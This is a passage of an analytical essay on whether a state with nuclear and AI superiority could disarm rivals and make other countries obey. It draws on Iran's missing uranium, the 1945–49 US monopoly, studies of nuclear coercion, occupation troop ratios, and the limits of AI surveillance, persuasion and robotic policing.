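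A state that has lost its warheads may still have the material and the people to make more. Nuclear weapons are well understood, and Pimpale thinks a country without advanced AI could produce them in bulk, though it would be expensive. Iran has never built a nuclear weapon, but the search for its uranium shows how hard it is to find out what survives an attack.

The American and Israeli strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Nearly 22,000 centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, stopped working, according to a think-tank estimate in Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025). But the strikes left Iran's enriched uranium unaccounted for. Before the attack Iran had about 440 kg enriched to 60 per cent. Enriching it to the 90 per cent needed for a bomb would take little further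 work and produce enough for ten bombs.

Inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily before the strikes, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. Since then Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites, and nobody outside the country can verify where the 440 kg is. Another 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium is unaccounted for. The agency said in a confidential report of 13 November 2026 that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material from peaceful use. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* adds that the agency does not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan. The agency had planned to inspect that plant on 13 June 2025, but the bombing began that day.

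Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, thinks much of the highly enriched uranium is still at Isfahan. In March 2026 he said that almost half had been in a tunnel complex there (Crellin, 2026, *Much of Iran's near-bomb-grade uranium likely to be in Isfahan*). By late April, with no new inspection to rely on, he was saying that most of it was at Isfahan (Lederer, 2026, *Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium Likely Is at the Isfahan Site*). A bomb needs about 44 kg, so an attacker that found and removed nine-tenths of the stock would still leave enough for one.

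Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* reports that before June 2025, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran would need three to six months to build a bomb if it tried. Afterwards the estimate rose to nine months to a year, and about 40 days of much heavier bombing in 2026 did not change it. The United States mostly attacked other targets in those weeks, so the campaign did not fully test what bombing could do to a nuclear programme. One former intelligence analyst also said that the uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach.

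Iran denies wanting a bomb and is not known to have built one in the year and a half since the first strikes. The estimates of how long it would take may also be too short, because Israel has killed leading nuclear scientists. David Albright, a former inspector, told Reuters that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". When scientists die, some of the practical skill needed to make a surviving written design work is lost.

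A disarmed great power would start from a much stronger position than Iran. The United States and Russia each have hundreds of tonnes of highly enriched uranium, roughly a thousand times Iran's stock of 60 per cent enriched uranium, and China has several tonnes or more. All three also have tested designs and many people who have built working warheads. To prevent rebuilding, the attacker would have to find nearly all the usable material or control the country.

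With constant satellite surveillance of every tunnel entrance, an attacker could bomb any truck that came out, but it would not know what had left before the surveillance began. In November 2026 the United States was offering up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which suggests that it had not learned the most important facts from its satellites and spies.

Inspectors could answer more of these questions, but continued threats can keep them out. Iran told the agency that talks on resuming inspections could not restart while Trump was threatening its nuclear sites. The Business Times reports that Iran has also accused the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' findings as cover for their attacks. An attacker might therefore delay rebuilding for years without being sure that the rebuilding had stopped. The attacker's missile defences might stop a handful of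 new warheads, but the attacker could not be certain that the state had built so few.

### The other nuclear powers

Disarming one rival leaves the other nuclear states armed. SIPRI estimated that at the start of 2025 France had 290 warheads, Britain 225, India 180, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea about 50. That is around 1,000 warheads outside the three largest arsenals.

Pimpale considers these six states much weaker than the United States, Russia and China, but notes that alliances might force an attacker to disarm several countries at once. If China attacked the United States, Article 5 of the NATO treaty would oblige Britain and France to treat it as an attack on themselves. North Korea has defence treaties with both China and Russia. If the outcomes were independent, an attacker with a 90 per cent chance of completely disarming each of three countries would have only a 73 per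 cent chance of disarming all three. But the outcomes would probably be correlated, because the attacker would use the same sensors and software against each country.

An ally might not retaliate. Article 5 lets each member take "such action as it deems necessary", and Pimpale calls it extremely unclear whether Britain and France would really attack China. A British prime minister who fired on China after the United States had lost its arsenal would risk the destruction of London and could not undo the American defeat. The attacker might reasonably expect restraint, but if it were wrong, its own cities could be destroyed.

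The remaining nuclear states could resist the attacker without retaliating on the victim's behalf. Their weapons protect their own territory, so the attacker could not dictate to them as it could to its victim. They would also have just seen that a disarming strike can work, and could raise their alert levels within hours or days. Non-nuclear countries with the necessary industry, such as Japan, would have a strong reason to build their own weapons.

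Some of these states might prefer an agreement with the attacker. India and Pakistan might still worry more about each other than about the attacker, and a small nuclear power could decide that resistance was more dangerous than cooperation. But an attacker that wanted to stop every possible rival could not rely on all of them to cooperate.

If an attacker could disarm Russia, disarming Britain and France as well might be only modestly harder. Sensors that can search an ocean for Russian submarines can also look for British and French ones, and Pimpale expects much the same tactics to work against the smaller arsenals. The greater obstacle for the United States would be political, because those arsenals belong to its allies. A president who had disarmed Russia and China would have to attack Britain and France, persuade them to disarm, or leave two nuclear arsenals outside American control.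 Britain depends on a shared stock of American-made missiles, which would give Washington some influence over time, but France builds its own missiles.

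## Would a monopoly of nuclear weapons and AI make other states obey?

An attacker that became the only state with nuclear weapons and advanced AI could destroy any city without fearing nuclear retaliation, but other governments might still refuse to obey it. The closest historical test is 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons.

### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

According to official figures, the United States had only 2 nuclear bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. Japan's surrender, within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, is the best example of a nuclear monopoly making another state obey. But historians disagree about how much the bombs contributed, because Japan had already lost most of its navy and the Soviet Union had just declared war on it.

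President Truman expected the US nuclear monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage. According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, he did not foresee how vehemently Stalin would react. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb. The historian David Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin then adopted a policy of "tenacity and steadfastness" because he feared that any compromise would look weak and invite more pressure.

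During the American nuclear monopoly, communists took power in Czechoslovakia and Stalin blockaded West Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a signal, though they could not carry atomic bombs. Western aircraft supplied West Berlin for almost a year until Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, and Soviet forces never tried to shoot them down. Holloway thinks the bomb made Stalin more cautious about war but also less willing to compromise. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, several years sooner than the CIA had thought probable.

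American officers had meanwhile studied the likely effects of their war plan, which called for atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities in about 30 days. In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, Harmon, Rice and colleagues (1949) assumed that every bomb would reach its target and estimated that the attacks would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another 4 million, and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, though not permanently. The Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, but would later run short of fuel.

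Harmon's committee concluded that the bombing would not by itself make the Soviet Union capitulate or critically weaken its leaders' control. For most Soviet people, it would confirm what their government had told them about foreign enemies and make them more willing to fight. That seems reasonable, since the country had just lost about 27 million people in a war without surrendering. The Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed in general but called the psychological conclusions "informed opinions", because nobody could test them. Harmon was an air force general, so his committee had no obvious reason to understate what bombers could do. It still recommended using the bomb early in any war, because the damage would help other forces win.

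Some Americans wanted a preventive war, attacking the Soviet Union before it could build an arsenal. The historian Marc Trachtenberg found that such thinking was common among American officials and officers until about 1954. Gentile notes that they were often cryptic about it, since striking first went against a powerful American ideal. In August 1950 Francis Matthews, the navy secretary, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the government disowned his speech. The next month the air force suspended the head of its war college, General Orvil Anderson, for similar remarks.

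*NSC 68*, a secret policy paper of April 1950, rejected preventive war partly because it expected that atomic attacks alone would not make Moscow capitulate and that the Soviet army would respond by overrunning most or all of Eurasia. It also expected that restoring order after such a war would be an enormous task, even if the United States won.

The American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s is weak evidence about a monopoly in the 2030s. Truman had few bombs and slow aircraft to deliver them, and Stalin could threaten Western Europe with his army. An attacker with thousands of missiles, good defences and a large lead in AI could do far more damage, and its victim might have no comparable way to respond. But Stalin's reasons for refusing to compromise did not depend on the number of American bombs. A government that expects each concession to bring another demand has a reason to refuse the first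 one, however strong its enemy is.

### Do nuclear threats make states give way?

Later crises provide more cases. In January 2013 the journal *International Organization* published two statistical studies that seemed to reach opposite conclusions. Matthew Kroenig wrote *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, and Sechser and Fuhrmann wrote *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*.

| | Sechser and Fuhrmann | Kroenig |
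|---|---|---|
| Cases | 210 military threats demanding that a state change something, 1918–2001 | 52 observations from 20 crises between nuclear states |
| Comparison | States with nuclear weapons and states without | States with larger and smaller arsenals |
| Success | The target complied before the threatener had to use force | The state achieved its main aims in the crisis |
| Finding | Nuclear states were no more likely to succeed | The state with more warheads won over half the time, the other about one time in six |

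Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion because they are of little use for conquest and using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the user. They do not dispute that nuclear weapons deter attacks. In their data, nuclear states made only ten successful threats, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*. Ten is too few to measure a success rate precisely. If the true average were ten, chance alone would produce six or fewer successes, or fourteen or more, about a quarter of the time.

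Kroenig argues that a state with more warheads expects to suffer less in a nuclear war, so it can run greater risks in a crisis. On the political science blog Duck of Minerva, he defended his finding as "strong and unambiguous" and said it held both for all states and for nuclear states alone. But he has few independent cases, because he counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, and several pairs can come from the same crisis. A state can also achieve its aims in a crisis without coercing anyone.

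Another contributor to Duck of Minerva pointed out that Sechser and Fuhrmann's data also showed no advantage for states with stronger conventional forces. They replied that theories of bargaining predict this, but the contributor thought this reply weakened their conclusion about nuclear weapons too. For example, a weak state might demand a village and a strong state a province, and each might succeed 30 per cent of the time, even though the strong state gains much more.

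Selection also skews the data, because a target that knows it would lose may give way before anyone openly threatens it, and the case is never recorded. Downes and Glaser argue in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* that the states left in most crises are therefore well matched, so nobody can predict the winner. They treat surprise threats separately because the target had no chance to avoid the crisis.

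A disarming strike would be that kind of surprise, and its victim would be far weaker than the states in most crises, so the statistics cannot show that the victim would refuse demands. They are still evidence against the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically make demands succeed. *Threading the Needle* (2025) also finds that nuclear superiority plays only a limited role. Superiority mostly helps states with weak conventional forces resist pressure, and such states often make nuclear threats only as a last resort.

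### Fighting a nuclear power without nuclear weapons

States without nuclear weapons have often fought nuclear powers. China sent its army against American forces in Korea in 1950, when the United States had about 300 nuclear bombs and China had none. According to Holloway, some Chinese leaders feared an atomic attack, while others argued that China's alliance with the Soviet Union would prevent one. American planners found few good targets in Korea and worried that bombing Chinese cities would widen the war. So China was partly relying on a nuclear-armed ally, which no opponent would have under a true monopoly.

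Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in 1973, although experts believe Israel already had nuclear weapons. Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, and Britain retook them with conventional forces. China invaded Vietnam in 1979 but withdrew after about a month, and the Vietnamese army stayed in Cambodia for another decade. In these wars, the states without nuclear weapons correctly expected that their enemies would not use them over a limited issue. A state demanding another's complete submission would have much more at stake, so its threats might be easier to believe.

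The American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan are better evidence about what happens after an army arrives. The United States had over half a million troops in South Vietnam at the peak, but North Vietnam took Saigon in 1975, two years after the last American combat troops left. In Afghanistan, American and allied Afghan forces drove the Taliban from power within weeks in 2001, but the Taliban fought on for twenty years and retook Kabul in August 2021. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that both wars were examples of a state with unquestioned technological dominance failing to impose its political preferences.

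In both wars, the enemy could retreat to places where American soldiers mostly did not follow, and it cared more about the outcome than American voters did. A state with a monopoly could attack those refuges and threaten any government that sheltered its enemies. It would still have to outlast them, and Iran's resistance in 2026 shows that heavy bombing is not always enough.

### How many soldiers would an occupation need?

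An attacker that could not rule by threats might occupy the country instead. In 1995, James Quinlivan, a mathematician at RAND, compared past operations and found that the more difficult ones, such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland, had needed about 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. This count includes local police and soldiers as well as foreign troops.

personnel needed = population × 20 ÷ 1,000

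| Population | Personnel needed | Total if each serves one year in three |
|---|---|---|
| 90 million, about the size of Iran | 1.8 million | 5.4 million |
| 145 million, about the size of Russia | 2.9 million | 8.7 million |
| 1.4 billion, about the size of China | 28 million | 84 million |

The United States has about 1.3 million active military personnel, so it could not occupy Iran at this ratio without conscription or a lot of local help. The figure of 28 million is probably more than the number of active soldiers in the world.

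The ratio is only a rule of thumb. Jeffrey Friedman studied 171 campaigns against insurgents and reported in 2011 that larger forces did somewhat better, but that no ratio, including 20 per 1,000, reliably separated success from failure. American and South Vietnamese forces together had about 80 personnel per 1,000 inhabitants in the late 1960s and still lost, though they were also fighting North Vietnam's regular army. The United States occupied Japan in 1945 with only about five or six soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants and met almost no violent resistance.

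Japan was easier to occupy because the emperor had ordered his people to surrender and Japanese officials kept governing. Britain ruled about 300 million people in India around 1900 with roughly 75,000 British soldiers, because Indians filled most of the army, the police and the lower civil service. The number of soldiers an occupier needs therefore depends heavily on how many local people will work for it. If four-fifths of the security personnel in China were Chinese, the occupier would still need 5.6 million of its own people, instead of 28 million, and would have to trust 22.4 million Chinese personnel with weapons.

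### Could AI replace the soldiers?

AI might remove the need for most of these people. Cameras, phones and payment records could show who was organising resistance, drones and robots could stop them, and AI persuasion could win over others before they joined.

Surveillance could also make threats more effective. Past occupiers often could not find resisters, so they punished whole villages, which gave innocent people little reason to obey. An occupier that could identify resisters could punish only them.

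But the system would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose that one person in 10,000 in a country of 1.4 billion is plotting against the occupier, or 140,000 people. A system that finds 99 per cent of them and wrongly accuses one innocent person in 1,000 would identify about 139,000 plotters and accuse 1.4 million innocent people. If the occupier punished everyone on the list, about ten out of eleven would be innocent, and people could no longer expect obedience to keep them safe. The occupier could instead use the list to decide whom to watch more closely, but it would need people or machines to do the watching.

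China has the most experience of high-technology surveillance, particularly in Xinjiang, where it detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims after 2016. It still recruited many police there. The researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted about 100,000 security jobs advertised in the region in a single year, roughly four for every 1,000 inhabitants. Better AI could now do some of that work. But China was using its own networks in territory it already controlled, whereas a foreign occupier would depend on cameras and power lines that local people could sabotage.

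The evidence that AI can persuade people has become much stronger. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An occupier could give every inhabitant a tireless, persuasive AI companion at little cost, and could hide who was running it.

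Nobody has shown that this would work on people whose cities the persuader had just attacked. Giving to charity is also much easier than accepting foreign rule. Even a campaign that persuaded 99 per cent of 1.4 billion people would leave 14 million unpersuaded, and the Taliban won with perhaps 60,000 full-time fighters. Persuasion might work better on officials, whose cooperation reduces the number of soldiers an occupier needs. The persuader could offer each official different arguments, bribes and threats.

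The evidence for robotic police is the weakest. Drones have killed a great many soldiers in Ukraine, and robots have helped capture positions there, but police also have to search homes, separate fighters from bystanders, arrest people without killing them and calm crowds. No state has shown that machines can do all this among a hostile population without large numbers of people helping.

If such robots existed, cost might not prevent their use. Suppose one robot working around the clock replaces four people and costs $30,000, the price Binder used for a factory robot. Controlling China's population would then take 7 million robots, at a cost of $210 billion. If residents destroyed 1 per cent of them every month, replacements would cost about $25 billion a year. The United States could afford that, so the robots' price is a less important uncertainty than whether they can control a hostile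 population.

Robots could also make it easier to carry out threats against people without making those people work any better. A drone can kill an engineer who refuses to repair a power station, but it may not be able to detect whether she is repairing it badly on purpose. This would matter less if the occupier's machines could run the economy themselves, because the occupier would then hardly need the population's cooperation, although it would still have to protect the machines.

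### Forbidding weapons without governing

A dominant state might not need to govern anyone. Under Pimpale's definition, it only has to stop its rivals from developing stronger technology, so it could leave their governments in place and bomb any factory or data centre that broke its rules. This is the strongest reply to the manpower argument, because aircraft and satellites can do much of the enforcement.

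Iraq is the best precedent for disarming a state without occupying it. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors destroyed much of Iraq's chemical weapons stock and dismantled its nuclear programme, while sanctions and American and British air patrols continued for years. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, but American investigators concluded in 2004 that he had never rebuilt the nuclear programme. Disarmament had therefore worked for twelve years without an occupation. The American government did not know this and invaded in 2003, partly to remove weapons Iraq no longer had.

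Disarming Germany after the First World War worked less well. The Treaty of Versailles limited its army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany was already training pilots secretly in the Soviet Union before the Allied inspectors left in 1927, and it later trained tank crews there. When Hitler openly rearmed in 1935, France and Britain probably still had the strength to stop him by force, but they were unwilling to use it.

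AI could make such a ban easier to enforce by monitoring satellite images and shipments continuously for decades. It would also make the ban harder to define. Iraq could do without a nuclear programme, but hospitals, banks and factories increasingly depend on the same chips that train powerful AI. Banning large data centres would keep a country poorer than its neighbours, which would give its people a strong reason to cheat. Allowing them under inspection would require inspectors who could tell an ordinary training run from a dangerous one.

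The dominant state would also have to keep enforcing the ban through every change of government. If each new government had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that seven in a row would do so is about 48 per cent. A dictatorship might be steadier than a democracy, but a new dictator could also change course. The state could hand enforcement to an AI that later governments could not switch off, but it would have to be willing to give up control of its most important policy.

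### Restraint inside the dominant state

A state that could dominate others might also choose not to. *Historical Trends on Preemption* suggests that the United States did not exploit its nuclear monopoly probably mainly because of a strong moral aversion to starting a war, although Bertrand Russell and Winston Churchill were among those who saw a logic in preventive war. *NSC 68* warned that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive" for Americans, and that doubts about whether the war was just would be even more common in Western Europe. It did allow the United States to strike first if a Soviet attack was already on its way.

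President Eisenhower objected to the number of dead. Pimpale quotes him as saying, "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." This objection would be weaker if AI made a strike far more precise. A leader might also feel pressure to act before losing the advantage, as American supporters of preventive war did when they saw the Soviet arsenal growing.

The law is a weak restraint. The UN Charter forbids attacking another state except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, but the Council cannot act against a permanent member that uses its veto. The American constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but Congress last did so in 1942, and presidents have fought many wars since. A secret disarming strike would also leave no time for public debate.

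Allies can do more, because a major power needs their bases and factories. In November 1950, Truman gave the impression that he might use atomic bombs in Korea. Clement Attlee, the British prime minister, flew to Washington within days to seek assurance that Truman was not actively considering it. An American president planning a disarming strike in the 2030s might still need Dutch chipmaking machines and radar sites in Britain and Greenland. Allies that objected could withhold their help, unless the United States had already replaced it or was ready to coerce them too.

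Leaders may also be unwilling to risk their own cities on a plan that nobody can rehearse. Winter-Levy argued that leaders can picture a nuclear war much more easily than a world where a rival has won the AI race, which should make them cautious about starting a nuclear war. But their fear of losing the race could grow if the rival's lead became visible.

Most of these restraints depend on people who can refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A leader who needs thousands of planners, pilots and police has to persuade most of them to obey. If AI did their work, far fewer people could refuse, so AI could make it harder to stop a leader from attempting domination as well as making domination easier to enforce.
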